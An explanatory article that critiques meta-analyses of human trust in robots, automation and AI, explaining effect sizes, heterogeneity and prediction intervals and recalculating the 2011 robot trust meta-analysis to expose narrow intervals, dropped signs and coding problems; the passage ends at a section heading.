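# Weaknesses of the evidence behind meta-analyses of trust in automation

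## How trust in automation is studied and how the results are pooled

Trust in automation is the attitude people hold toward machines that act or decide on their behalf, such as autopilots, diagnostic software, warehouse robots and chatbots. Psychologists and engineers have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with laboratory experiments and questionnaires, to learn what leads people to trust a system and when they trust it too much or too little. A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of many such studies into one average. Since 2011 several research groups have published meta-analyses of trust in robots, in automation generally and in artificial intelligence (AI). Peter Hancock, a psychologist at the University of Central Florida, led the 2011 analysis. Hancock (2021) wrote in *Trust in AI*, a set of slides for a US National Academies workshop, that "any meta-analysis is only as useful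 as the studies which compose it."

### Trust and reliance

Many researchers use the definition of trust in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004): a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. Reliance is the person's behavior, such as following the system's advice, switching it on, or leaving it alone to work. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance." In their model, which draws on social psychology, beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behavior if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect the choice.

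Some researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is an intention, and others define it as the risky act itself. This disagreement affects the pooled results. *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) combined 21 studies, of which nine measured trust only by questionnaire, three only by behavior, and nine by both. An average of these studies mixes what people said about a robot with what they did, such as how much they invested with it in a money game.

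People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and undermined their benefit. They use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and the system's real capabilities. The effect sizes in the meta-analyses mostly reflect differences in the amount of trust, whether or not that trust was warranted.

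### A typical experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people trust a more accurate baggage-screening aid more than a less accurate one. She recruits forty students, or paid participants from an online platform such as Prolific. After practicing on a few X-ray images, each participant is randomly assigned to an aid that is right 95% of the time or one that is right 70% of the time. For half an hour, participants look at images, see whether the aid flags each one and decide whether to search the bag. The software records how often they follow the aid, which is a measure of reliance. At the end, they rate statements such as "I can depend on this aid" from 1 to 7, and the average is their trust score.

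This example is invented, but published experiments follow a similar plan. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues (2021) ran two online studies using videos of a person and a robot interacting. In the first, they varied how well the robot played a game and how humanlike it was. Each participant saw only one of the four resulting versions, which is called a 2 × 2 between-subjects design. Fifteen of the 21 studies that McKenna and colleagues pooled were between-subjects. In three others, every participant tried every version, and the last three mixed the two designs. The tasks included a card-matching game in which three robots offered answers, a driving simulation in which participants could hand over control to the car, and a robot's request to be let into a dormitory.

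Most of this research measures trust only once. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that researchers measured trust in robots almost exclusively by self-report, after a single interaction. In other studies, researchers don't manipulate anything. They ask people about, for example, their personality and their trust in a robot, and calculate how strongly the answers correlate.

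### From papers to effect sizes

A meta-analysis begins with a search. McKenna and colleagues looked in research databases for papers from January 2011 to June 2020 that contained the terms "human-robot interaction", "robot" and "trust". One author screened 5,309 abstracts and kept 583. Two authors then assessed those independently, settled their disagreements in a meeting and kept 85. Only 21 of these had enough data for the calculation, and the team had to estimate the group sizes in one study by dividing its total sample by the number of groups.

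The inclusion rules of a meta-analysis limit the kinds of people and evidence its average can represent. In 2011, Hancock and colleagues included a paper only if it measured trust as an outcome, the trust was in a robot, participants had watched or dealt with that robot in physical or virtual form, and the paper reported enough statistics. Their search included dissertations and Army technical reports. A later analysis of trust in AI, whose rules Hancock listed in the 2021 slides, accepted only peer-reviewed journals and conference proceedings, and excluded participants under 18 and medical populations.

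The next step is coding, which means sorting the results into categories. Hancock and colleagues sorted them by factor, meaning anything that researchers test as an influence on trust, and put the factors into three groups. Robot factors cover performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as humanlike appearance. Human factors cover abilities and traits, from training to personality. Environment factors cover the team and the task. Coding takes judgment. McKenna and colleagues sorted by the kind of risk a participant faced, and their two coders often disagreed because every category involved some doubt about the robot's competence. For example, they put one comparison of navigation algorithms in the category for large robots at close quarters, though it also concerned how well the robot performed.

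The analysts then convert each result to a common scale, because one laboratory's seven-point questionnaire does not match another's hundred-point slider. For two groups the usual effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between the group means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

If participants gave the accurate aid a mean trust score of 5.2 and the inaccurate one 4.2, and the standard deviation was 1.0, then d = 1.0. Small samples inflate d slightly. Hedges' g corrects for this by multiplying d by 1 − 3/(4(N − 2) − 1), where N is the number of participants, so with forty people 1.00 becomes 0.98. For two measurements on the same people, the effect size is the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1. Hancock and colleagues followed the convention that small, medium and large effects are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for d, and 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40 for r. When a paper omits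 the means, an analyst can often recover d from a test statistic. For two independent groups, d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

One study can yield several effect sizes. The 2011 analysis drew 69 correlational effect sizes from 10 papers and 47 experimental ones from 11. McKenna and colleagues took three from a single experiment by comparing its three groups in pairs. Each group appears in two of the comparisons, so the three effect sizes are not independent. Analysts can average the effect sizes within each study before pooling, or use a model that nests them within studies. Counting them as separate studies makes the pooled estimate look more precise than it is.

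### Weighting and averaging

A large study locates an effect more precisely than a small one, so analysts weight each effect size by the inverse of its variance, w = 1/v. With two equal groups v is roughly 4/N. Take three invented studies of the screening aid:

| Study | Participants | d | v | Share of weight, fixed-effect | Share of weight, random-effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 12% | 26% |
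| B | 100 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 29% | 35% |
| C | 200 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 59% | 39% |

The weights are 10, 25 and 50, and the pooled estimate is the weighted average:

pooled d = Σwd / Σw = (10 × 1.0 + 25 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.1) / 85 = 0.35

Its standard error is 1/√Σw = 0.108. The 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.14 to 0.57. (For correlations, analysts usually average the transformed value z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a variance of 1/(N − 3), and convert back at the end.)

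This calculation uses the fixed-effect model, in which the analyst assumes that all three studies estimate one true effect and that their results differ only by chance in who took part. In the random-effects model, the true effect can vary from study to study with the task, the machine or the participants. Guddat, Grouven and colleagues (2012), in *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses*, stress that this second model estimates the mean of a distribution of true effects rather than a single true effect. McKenna and colleagues chose random effects because their studies differed in samples, designs and measures of trust, as studies do in nearly all collections in this field.

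Variation in the true effects is called heterogeneity. To estimate it, the analyst adds up the weighted squared distances from the fixed-effect average:

Q = Σw(d − pooled d)²

If chance were the only source of difference, Q would come out near k − 1, where k is the number of studies. Here it is 8.9 against an expected 2. The statistic I² = (Q − (k − 1))/Q gives the share of the observed variation that chance does not account for, in this case 78%. A second statistic, τ² (tau squared), is the variance of the true effects themselves. The most common formula is

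τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

which gives 0.147, and so a standard deviation τ of 0.38.

Random-effects weights are 1/(v + τ²). Because τ² is the same for every study, adding it makes the weights more equal, and the smallest study's share more than doubles. The pooled estimate for the same three studies rises from 0.35, a small-to-medium effect, to 0.51, a medium one, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.01. The random-effects model fits the variation better, but it also gives small studies more influence, which makes the estimate less accurate if small studies tend to overestimate the effect. The gap between the models is sometimes smaller. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, ran both on the same studies and got correlations of 0.204 and 0.196, though the random-effects confidence interval was about twice as wide.

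### Confidence and prediction intervals

A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about the average effect. Someone about to install a particular system needs to know something else, namely how far the effect in that one setting may lie from the average. For this there is the prediction interval, the range in which one should expect the true effect in a new, comparable setting to fall:

pooled estimate ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

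SE is the standard error of the pooled estimate, and t is a multiplier close to 2 when there are many studies. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a medical review, used a rougher version, the pooled estimate plus or minus 2τ. For the three invented studies, the rougher version gives a range of −0.26 to 1.28. On average people trust the better aid more, but in some settings they may trust it no more, or even less.

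Adding more studies would leave the prediction interval wide. With a hundred times as many studies like these and τ unchanged at 0.38, the confidence interval would shrink to between 0.46 and 0.56, but the prediction interval would still stretch from about −0.25 to 1.27. The same contrast appears in real data from the main analysis by McKenna and colleagues, which has a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.59 and a prediction interval from −0.74 to 1.45.

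Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, regard the prediction interval as the statistic that shows whether a treatment always helps or sometimes harms. But a handful of studies is too few to estimate τ, the standard deviation of true effects across studies, precisely. With three studies the usual multiplier t is 12.7, and the full formula gives an interval from −5.3 to 6.4, which is too wide to be useful. *Response to commentary on “pembrolizumab in gestational trophoblastic neoplasia”*, a 2025 letter about a cancer drug, defends leaving the interval out for this reason and cites statisticians who find it often unreliable with fewer than ten studies. This is a fair reason to omit the prediction interval, but the confidence interval still doesn't answer the installer's question.

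### Correlation and cause

When a researcher randomly assigns people to an accurate or an inaccurate aid, the two groups differ, on average, only in the aid, so she can attribute a difference in trust to it. A correlation in a survey is harder to interpret. If people who rate a robot as reliable also report trusting it, its reliability may have caused their trust. But people who already trusted it may have judged its mistakes leniently, and a general fondness for gadgets may have raised both ratings. Some people also choose high numbers whatever the statement, which is enough to produce a correlation when both ratings come from one questionnaire.

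Pooling does not correct a flaw that the studies share, so combining fifty surveys with the same flaw gives a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Atf and Lewis report a pooled correlation and conclude that explainability "does indeed bolster trust". This causal conclusion holds only to the extent that the pooled studies varied the explanations and randomly assigned people to them. Researchers cannot run such an experiment on personality or age, because they cannot assign either to a participant.

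The same caution applies to comparisons between groups of studies, even if every study was a sound experiment. Experiments on a robot's reliability may use different tasks, machines and participants from experiments on its appearance. A larger average effect for reliability could come from any of those differences.

### The main meta-analyses

Some reviewers do not pool results. Hoff and Bashir, in *Trust in automation* (2015), reviewed 101 papers with 127 studies from January 2002 to June 2013, all of them experiments in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal. They organized the findings into a model with three layers: a person's general tendency to trust, the influence of the situation, and what the person has learned about the system. Such a review can include studies that report too few statistics to calculate an effect size, and it does not have to combine unlike experiments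 into one number. But it gives no estimate of how large an effect is, and readers have to rely on the reviewers' judgment where studies conflict.

Schaefer and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, extended the 2011 work from robots to all kinds of automation. Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Trust in Robots*, updated the 2011 work on robots, and Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, pooled studies of trust in AI. The abstract of the 2021 update does not give the number of studies. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, count 45 in a recent meta-analysis of trust in human-robot interaction, which is almost certainly the 2021 update, judging by its subject and date.

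| Authors | Year | Subject | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues | 2011 | Trust in robots | 10 with correlations, 11 with experimental comparisons |
| Schaefer and colleagues | 2016 | Trust in automation | 16 with correlations, 30 with pairwise comparisons |
| Hancock and colleagues | 2021 | Trust in robots, updated | Probably 45 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 2023 | Trust in AI | 65 articles |
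| McKenna and colleagues | 2024 | Vulnerability and trust in robots | 21 |
| Atf and Lewis | 2025 | Explainability and trust in AI | 90 |

Designers cite these analyses for guidance on what to change in a system. The 2011 analysis presented its estimates for use in design and training guidelines, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that theirs would let designers raise or lower trust as required. Procurers cite them because operators may not use equipment they distrust, as happened with a robot system that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. The Army Research Laboratory supported the 2011 analysis and issued its own version as *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (2011).

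## The 2011 robot meta-analysis, recalculated from its tables

The 2011 meta-analysis of trust in robots is unusually easy to check. The journal article gives the pooled estimates and associated variances. The Army version, issued two months later, also lists every effect size by paper. With both, a reader can recalculate most of the results and see how much they depend on a few studies.

### The published estimates

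Hancock and colleagues collected 168 articles. They rejected 78 that concerned trust in something other than a robot, 42 that reported no data, and 29 that had data but either did not measure trust as an outcome or left out the statistics for an effect size, leaving 19. The journal article instead gives 29 as the number of empirical papers they collected, which is probably a mistake, since only the Army figures add up. Ten papers supplied correlations and twelve supplied experimental effects, but two of the twelve described the same data, so the team counted 11 experimental studies. Hancock and colleagues remark that the experiments "produced a similar pattern" to the correlations, but four papers appear in both analyses, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems.

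Across all factors, the average correlation was 0.26 and the average experimental effect was d = 0.71. Robot performance had the largest effects, with r = 0.34 from five papers and d = 0.71 from two. The effects of human factors were close to zero, with r = 0.09 from seven papers and d = −0.02 from two. Environmental factors fell between robot performance and human factors in the experiments (d = 0.47, five papers) but were barely stronger than human factors in the correlations (r = 0.11, four papers). Hancock and colleagues concluded that designers should treat a robot's performance and attributes as the primary drivers of trust. None of their experimental confidence intervals included zero, which gave them some confidence that the effects were "consistent and real."

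### Confidence intervals that leave out disagreement between studies

Most rows in the tables list both the variance that sampling error alone would produce, given the number of participants, and the variance observed across the study results. For the five performance correlations, these are 0.01 and 0.43, so the observed variance is about forty times what chance would produce.

The calculations below are not in either publication. They are approximate because they use rounded figures and weight the studies equally, as neither publication includes the weights.

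If the confidence interval reflects sampling error alone, its half-width for performance should be

1.96 × √(0.01/5) ≈ 0.09

which gives 0.25 to 0.43, exactly the published interval. The same sum reproduces every other published interval to within about 0.01. The intervals therefore leave out the disagreement between studies altogether. Putting the observed variance in its place gives

1.96 × √(0.43/5) ≈ 0.57

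and an interval from −0.23 to 0.91.

| Factor | k | Estimate | Published 95% interval | Recalculated interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlations (r)** | | | | |
| All factors | 10 | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 | 0.03 to 0.49 |
| Robot | 8 | 0.24 | 0.16 to 0.31 | −0.08 to 0.56 |
| Robot performance | 5 | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 | −0.23 to 0.91 |
| Robot attributes | 5 | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.15 | −0.22 to 0.28 |
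| Human | 7 | 0.09 | 0.00 to 0.19 | −0.19 to 0.37 |
| Environment | 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 | −0.22 to 0.44 |
| **Experiments (d)** | | | | |
| All factors | 11 | 0.71 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Robot | 8 | 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.85 | 0.40 to 0.94 |
| Robot performance | 2 | 0.71 | None | Not possible |
| Robot attributes | 8 | 0.47 | 0.28 to 0.65 | 0.12 to 0.82 |
| Human | 2 | −0.02 | None | Not possible |
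| Environment | 5 | 0.47 | 0.23 to 0.71 | 0.07 to 0.87 |

The experimental results hold up much better than the correlations. Every experimental interval in the table still excludes zero, while among the correlations only the interval for the average across all factors does. These wider intervals are still somewhat too narrow, because 1.96 is the right multiplier only when there are many studies. With five studies it should be 2.78, which widens the interval for the performance correlation to −0.47 to 1.15, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1. With the proper multipliers, the intervals for the average correlation (−0.01 to 0.53) and the experimental effect of the environment (−0.10 to 1.04) include zero. The interval for the average experimental effect (0.37 to 1.05) still excludes it.

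In the text of the journal article, Hancock and colleagues write that the correlational intervals for human and environmental factors both included zero, and they infer that neither is strongly associated with trust. But their table gives the environmental interval as 0.02 to 0.20, which excludes zero. The recalculated interval is wider and includes zero, which supports the text.

The narrow intervals are suitable if an analyst wants to know only the average effect in these particular papers, because sampling error is then the only source of uncertainty. But a design guideline applies to robots that nobody has studied yet, so it should rest on an interval that allows for the next study differing from the last five. With such an interval, the ranking of factors becomes uncertain. The correlation for performance exceeds the one for human factors by 0.25, but the standard error of that difference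 is about 0.33.

### The five papers behind the performance correlation

The individual effect sizes show where the disagreement comes from. Tenney, Rogers and Pew's 1998 paper on pilots' opinions of cockpit automation contributes a correlation of 0.86. Biros, Daly and Gunsch's 2004 paper on automation and detecting deception contributes five, which average 0.62. A 2010 paper by Looije and others on a robotic health assistant for older adults contributes one of 0.20. Eleven correlations from Ross's *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (2008) average 0.03. The last correlation, −0.44, comes from Kidd and Breazeal's *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions* (2004), whose first experiment compared people's responses to a robot, an animated character and a human.

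Judging by their titles, the two papers with strong positive correlations are not about robots. The inclusion rules admitted only studies of trust in robots and specifically excluded studies of decision aids. In the Army version, Hancock and colleagues list the deception paper both among the automation studies they rejected and among the studies they analyzed. Without these two papers, the simple average of the remaining three is −0.07. The published 0.34 therefore depends on two papers that the rules should probably have excluded. The negative average doesn't show that people trust unreliable robots more, because three papers ranging from −0.44 to 0.20 can't establish much in either direction.

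The published variance is 0.43, but the five averages have a variance of only about 0.26. Perhaps the team calculated the published figure on the transformed scale that analysts use for correlations, which spreads out values near 1. The interval includes zero either way. It runs from −0.11 to 0.79 with a variance of 0.26, and from −0.21 to 0.73 if 0.43 is treated as a variance on the transformed scale.

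### The two papers behind the performance experiments

The experimental estimate for performance combines two studies. Ross's dissertation has an average effect of 0.71, and Tsui, Desai and Yanco's *Considering the bystander's perspective for indirect human-robot interaction* (2010) has an average of 0.74. Hancock and colleagues warned that having only two studies "may bring into question the stability of the effect," but added that each had a sizable effect that supported the finding.

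Ross ran four experiments for a dissertation that Hancock co-supervised at the University of Central Florida. Participants watched five-second video clips of an office building, supposedly filmed by unmanned ground vehicles, and looked for terrorists, unconscious civilians and bombs. Ross used the first two experiments to set the pace of the task and the difficulty of the clips. In the third, 120 people received advice from an automated aid that was right between 75% and 99% of the time, and 20 others worked without one. Trust in the aid rose with its reliability (r = 0.29).

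The fourth experiment had 330 participants, who watched two video feeds at once. Most had a separate adviser for each feed. Either both advisers were right 95% of the time, both were right 75% of the time, or one was right 95% of the time and the other 75%. Ross told some participants that the advisers were two robots of the same type, others that they were two different robots, and others that they were two students who had already taken part. All the advice came from the same software and appeared beside a picture of a robot or a face. On a nine-point scale, average trust was 7.07 when both advisers were right 95% of the time and 5.59 when both were right 75% of the time.

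This is decent evidence that people trust accurate advice more than inaccurate advice, but it is only weakly related to robots, since no participant encountered one except as a picture. The nine reliability effects in the Army list also seem to include trust in the supposed students. Three pairwise comparisons of reliability for each of three kinds of adviser would produce exactly nine effects. Trust in the supposed students averaged 6.65 when their advice was accurate and 5.40 when it was poor, which gives d = 0.76, a figure in the list. If this reading is right, a third of the dissertation's evidence on robot reliability concerns trust in people. Leaving out the three entries most likely to be about students would raise its average only from 0.71 to 0.77, so the concern is whether the average measures trust in robots.

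The paper by Tsui and colleagues is a two-page conference paper. The Army list puts the paper's six performance effects under "behaviors," and the paper's main finding is that participants generally trusted slower robots more than faster ones. Speed is a different property from reliability. Of the two averages, 0.71 and 0.74, one comes from the accuracy of advice and the other from how fast a machine moves, so their similarity is not a replication.

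The effects behind each average also vary widely. The dissertation's nine effects run from −0.08 to 1.12, and the six for robot speed run from −0.26 to 1.54. Two sets of numbers this scattered can easily have similar averages by chance.

The shortage of studies goes beyond performance. Hancock and colleagues name about thirty factors that might influence trust, from training to task complexity, but the experiments tested ten of them. Five of the ten, including reliability, have one study each, and one study can't show how much a factor's effect varies between settings. Grouping factors into broad categories raises k to two, five or eight, but it averages results on different questions. The environment category, for example, mixes national culture, communication style and type of task.

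### Prediction intervals from very few studies

A prediction interval also requires τ², the variance of the true effects. The published residual variance, which is what remains after subtracting sampling error, can stand in for it. For the experiments as a whole it is 0.16, and the prediction interval is

0.71 ± 2.26 × √(0.16 + 0.26/11) ≈ −0.26 to 1.68

The average effect is clearly positive, but the effect of a new factor in a new setting could be anywhere from slightly negative to very large.

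For the five performance correlations, the same formula gives

0.34 ± 3.18 × √(0.42 + 0.43/5) ≈ −1.92 to 2.60

which is impossible, since correlations stop at −1 and 1. Working on the transformed scale and converting back gives −0.96 to 0.99, or practically every correlation there is. The rougher method, the estimate plus or minus 2τ, gives −0.74 to 0.93 on the same scale. Anyone who consulted these five papers to predict how strongly performance and trust would go together for a new robot would learn almost nothing.

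This width comes partly from real disagreement between studies and partly from the difficulty of measuring that disagreement with only a few of them. The table shows how far the true standard deviation of a field's effects could plausibly lie from an estimate based on the available studies, assuming the effects follow a bell curve.

| Number of studies | True spread, as a multiple of the estimate (95% interval) |
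|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 11 | 0.70 to 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.2 |

With only two studies, the estimated spread depends on a single difference, so it will be tiny if their results happen to be close, whatever the true spread is. The averages of 0.71 and 0.74 imply a standard deviation of about 0.02, but that estimate could be too small by a factor of 32. The true value could therefore be more than half a standard deviation of trust, which is as much spread as the whole set of 11 experiments shows. The usual formula for a prediction interval needs at least three studies, so it can't be used here. With five studies, the estimate of spread could still be too small by a factor of nearly three, which makes it a poor basis for a forecast. It could also be too large, because the five performance papers may happen to disagree more than the field as a whole does.

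### Several effects from one paper

The dissertation supplied 26 of the 69 correlations, and it and the paper on robot speed together supplied 24 of the 47 experimental effects. The way an analyst handles multiple effects from the same source can change both the estimate and its apparent precision.

Effects from one paper usually share participants, questionnaires and procedures, so they tend to err together. If one group in an experiment happens to contain unusually trusting people, every comparison that involves the group is off in a related way. In an experiment with three groups, the difference between the first and third is simply the sum of the other two differences, and it adds no information. For m effects that each have variance v and correlate with one another at ρ, the variance of their average is

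v × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

A sampling variance of 0.07 per effect is typical of the robot experiments. The average of nine such effects would have a standard error of 0.09 if they were independent, but 0.20 if they correlated at 0.5, as two comparisons do when they share a group. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would report a confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be.

The five papers contain 19 performance correlations. Counting each as a separate study would shrink the half-width of the published interval from 0.09 to about 0.04 without adding any participants. The dissertation would then supply 11 of the 19 values, and the simple average would fall from 0.25 to 0.21.

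Hancock and colleagues seem to have avoided this. They say they chose their statistical software partly because it could handle effect sizes that aren't independent, and the published figures suggest that they first averaged the effects within each paper. The dissertation's nine reliability effects average 0.71 and its six speed effects average 0.74 (0.735 before rounding), the same values as in the journal article.

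Averaging within papers does not remove the dependence between rows, because the same participants can contribute to several rows. All eight experimental studies of robot factors count toward the estimate for robot attributes, and two of them also supply the entire estimate for performance. The overall row for robot factors therefore reuses the evidence in the rows beneath it.

### The missing minus signs

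Two of the 11 experimental studies had negative average effects. Participants trusted a socially intelligent robot less than a socially clumsy one (−0.43), and older adults trusted robots less than young adults did (−0.88). The simple average of all 11 studies is 0.47 with the minus signs and 0.71 without them, and 0.71 is the published experimental average. The variance is 0.58 with the signs and 0.27 without them, compared with 0.26 in the published table. For the eight robot studies, the average is 0.56 with the signs and 0.67 without them, and the published figure is also 0.67. An unusual set of weights could in principle produce these matches, but dropped signs are a more likely cause.

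Ignoring the sign of an effect can be reasonable. In one study, Americans trusted a robot more than Chinese participants did, and in another, Chinese participants trusted one more than Germans did. Both count as positive effects of culture, because cultures can't be ranked from less to more. An average of absolute differences is a fair measure of how much trust differs between conditions, regardless of direction.

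But testing that average against zero is a mistake, because absolute differences are never negative and their average is above zero even if nothing has any effect. If the factors had no effect, studies with a sampling variance of 0.09 would produce an average absolute difference of about 0.24. The recalculated interval of 0.41 to 1.01 is entirely above 0.24, so the experiments do show that some of these factors change trust ratings. With the signs restored, the interval is 0.02 to 0.92, which barely excludes zero.

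The published estimate for human factors, −0.02, is hard to reconcile with the two studies behind it, which have effects of 0.01 for gender and −0.88 for age. Weighted equally, they average −0.44, close to a medium effect. To get −0.02, the age study would have to carry about 3% of the weight. If weight followed sample size, that would be roughly 7 of the 202 participants, hardly enough to compare young and older adults. The figure is most likely a misprint or a miscalculation, and it is the main experimental support for the claim that human factors have very small effects.

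Hancock and colleagues warned against concluding that human characteristics are unimportant, and wrote that the weak result may reflect a lack of data. The correlations support their caution. Averaged within each paper, they range from −0.18 to 0.58 and cover traits as different as personality, attentiveness and comfort with robots. The pooled correlation is 0.09 because strong positive results and negative ones partly cancel.

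### Are the effects "consistent and real"?

The meta-analysis's results are not "consistent" by its own standard. Hancock and colleagues used a rule of thumb that studies are consistent enough if sampling error explains at least 75% of the variance in their results. In the experiments they analysed, it explained 36% overall, 48% for robot factors and 27% for robot attributes. In the correlations, it explained 5% overall and 3% for performance. They suggested that these figures might be low because there were few studies. That is possible, but with few studies, an estimate of how much results differ can be too low as well as too high, so a wider interval would be sensible. The published intervals are as narrow as they would be if the studies agreed perfectly. An interval that excludes zero doesn't establish consistency either, because it concerns only the average.

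The claim that the effect is "real" has more support. The average experimental effect remains after recalculation, and the effect of reliability in Ross's fourth experiment was far too large to be chance. But the studies measured something narrower than the word "trust" suggests. Nearly all the results are one-time questionnaire ratings. In the Army version, Hancock and colleagues called the data "only weakly diagnostic" of what soldiers do in the real world. That sentence does not appear in the journal article.

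The remaining claim is the ranking, which puts performance ahead of everything else. Comparisons within the two performance papers support it better than any comparison between rows of the pooled table, because each paper used the same participants and questionnaires for both performance and type. In the dissertation, changing the advisers' accuracy shifted trust by 0.71, and changing the type of adviser shifted it by 0.06. In the other paper, the figures were 0.74 for the robot's speed and −0.27 for its type.

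Even so, the size of an effect depends on how much the experimenter varies the factor. Ross compared an adviser that was right 75% of the time with one that was right 95% of the time. The two robot types were pictures of small wheeled machines that differed in color and shape. Comparing a humanoid with a tank might have produced a larger effect, and a smaller difference in accuracy would probably have produced a smaller one. In the third experiment, people whose aid was right 80%, 85% or 90% of the time did not trust it significantly more than people whose aid was right 75% of the time.

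## How much evidence the later meta-analyses added

The 2011 analysis had two experimental papers on robot performance and two on the people who use robots. Later analysts have had far more studies to draw on, especially on AI, but the new studies cluster on a few questions. Dozens now address how well an AI system performs and how well it explains itself, while many other factors still have only a handful of studies or none.

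### Human factors: from −0.02 to 0.49

In 2016, Schaefer and colleagues widened the subject from robots to every kind of automation. They pooled 164 pairwise comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16. The average experimental effect was g = 0.48, compared with 0.71 for robots in 2011, and the average correlation was 0.34, compared with 0.26. The biggest change was in human factors, whose experimental effect rose from −0.02 to 0.49. At face value, that makes them nearly as important as the characteristics of the automation itself, whose effect was 0.53.

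Part of this change is probably an artifact, because the −0.02 is most likely an error. If the team had dropped the minus sign from the study of age, as it seems to have done with other results, the two 2011 studies would have averaged about 0.45, close to the 2016 figure. If the 2016 average also ignores direction, 0.49 means that groups of people typically differed in trust by about half a standard deviation, not that any particular trait or kind of training raises trust by that much.

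The new rules also made articles on automation other than robots eligible, which brought in studies that already existed. The 2016 estimate is therefore weak evidence that researchers had learned more about the people who use robots.

The 2016 collection also cannot be the 2011 collection with additions. The 2011 analysis used 69 correlations and the 2016 one, with more papers, used 63, so some of the robot results must have been dropped. In an Army report that preceded the 2016 paper, also titled *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, the team set out to compare findings on automation with its previous findings on robots, which suggests that it kept the two collections largely separate. That would explain why Schaefer and colleagues found too few effects to calculate an estimate for environmental factors (teams, tasks and settings), even though the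 2011 analysis had five experimental papers on them.

The experiments and the correlations also disagree about what matters most. A correlation converts to a standardized difference by the formula

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

so the correlation of 0.16 for human factors corresponds to d = 0.32, and the 0.41 for automation factors corresponds to d = 0.90. In the correlations the machine's characteristics matter almost three times as much as the user's, and in the experiments they matter about equally. One likely reason is that existing trust colors people's ratings of a system's reliability, which inflates that correlation but not the one between trust and age.

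### New robot studies since 2011

McKenna and colleagues accepted only papers published from January 2011 onward, so none of their 21 studies can have been in the 2011 analysis. This makes their review a cleaner test of whether the robot evidence has grown. Their pooled estimate of 0.36 is half the 2011 average, but they kept the minus signs, which the 2011 average ignored. Their results average 0.41 with the signs and 0.56 without them when averaged first within each study and then across studies with equal weights. The corresponding figures for the 2011 experiments are 0.47 and 0.71. The newer robot studies therefore found somewhat smaller but broadly similar effects.

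The causes of these effects are harder to identify. The 36 comparisons include a robot versus a tablet computer, an averted gaze versus a constant one, and neutral remarks versus remarks in which the robot admitted vulnerability. The sign of each effect depends on which condition the analysts treated as the baseline, so a positive average does not show that "robot design" improves trust. Hafızoğlu and Sen examined a partner's reputation or past conduct in two papers, but most of the specific factors have only one study each, as five of the ten did in 2011.

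McKenna and colleagues sorted the studies by what the participant risked, which gave larger groups. Each interval in this table is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times its published standard error.

| What the participant risked | Studies | Estimate (g) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot might do the task badly | 7 | 0.49 | 0.24 to 0.74 |
| The robot might misuse personal information | 4 | 0.26 | −0.13 to 0.65 |
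| Losing money in a game | 5 | 0.26 | −0.01 to 0.53 |
| Harm from a large robot nearby | 3 | 0.13 | −0.44 to 0.70 |

From these estimates they concluded that developers should concentrate on performance, and that people find it hard to trust large robots. But the difference between the four groups was not significant in their test (p = 0.53). They based the conclusion on a second version of the model (p < 0.001), which tests whether the group averages are all zero. One clearly positive group is enough to reject that. The gap between the first and last groups is 0.36, with a standard error of about 0.32. The interval from three studies, −0.44 to 0.70, also contains the estimate for the first group, so those studies can't show that large robots are hard to trust.

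In the seven studies in the first group, participants had to rely on a robot of uncertain competence. The experimenters varied the robot's gaze, voice, body or remarks, or what participants knew about it, but none of the studies compared a more accurate robot with a less accurate one. They therefore don't concern performance as a developer would understand it, and they add no direct evidence about the factor that the 2011 analysis ranked first on the basis of two experiments.

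With groups this small, one coding decision can matter a great deal. In one study, a robot asked to enter a dormitory. McKenna and colleagues describe this study under requests for personal information, but their data table puts it with the large robots, where it is one of three studies.

### The four outliers

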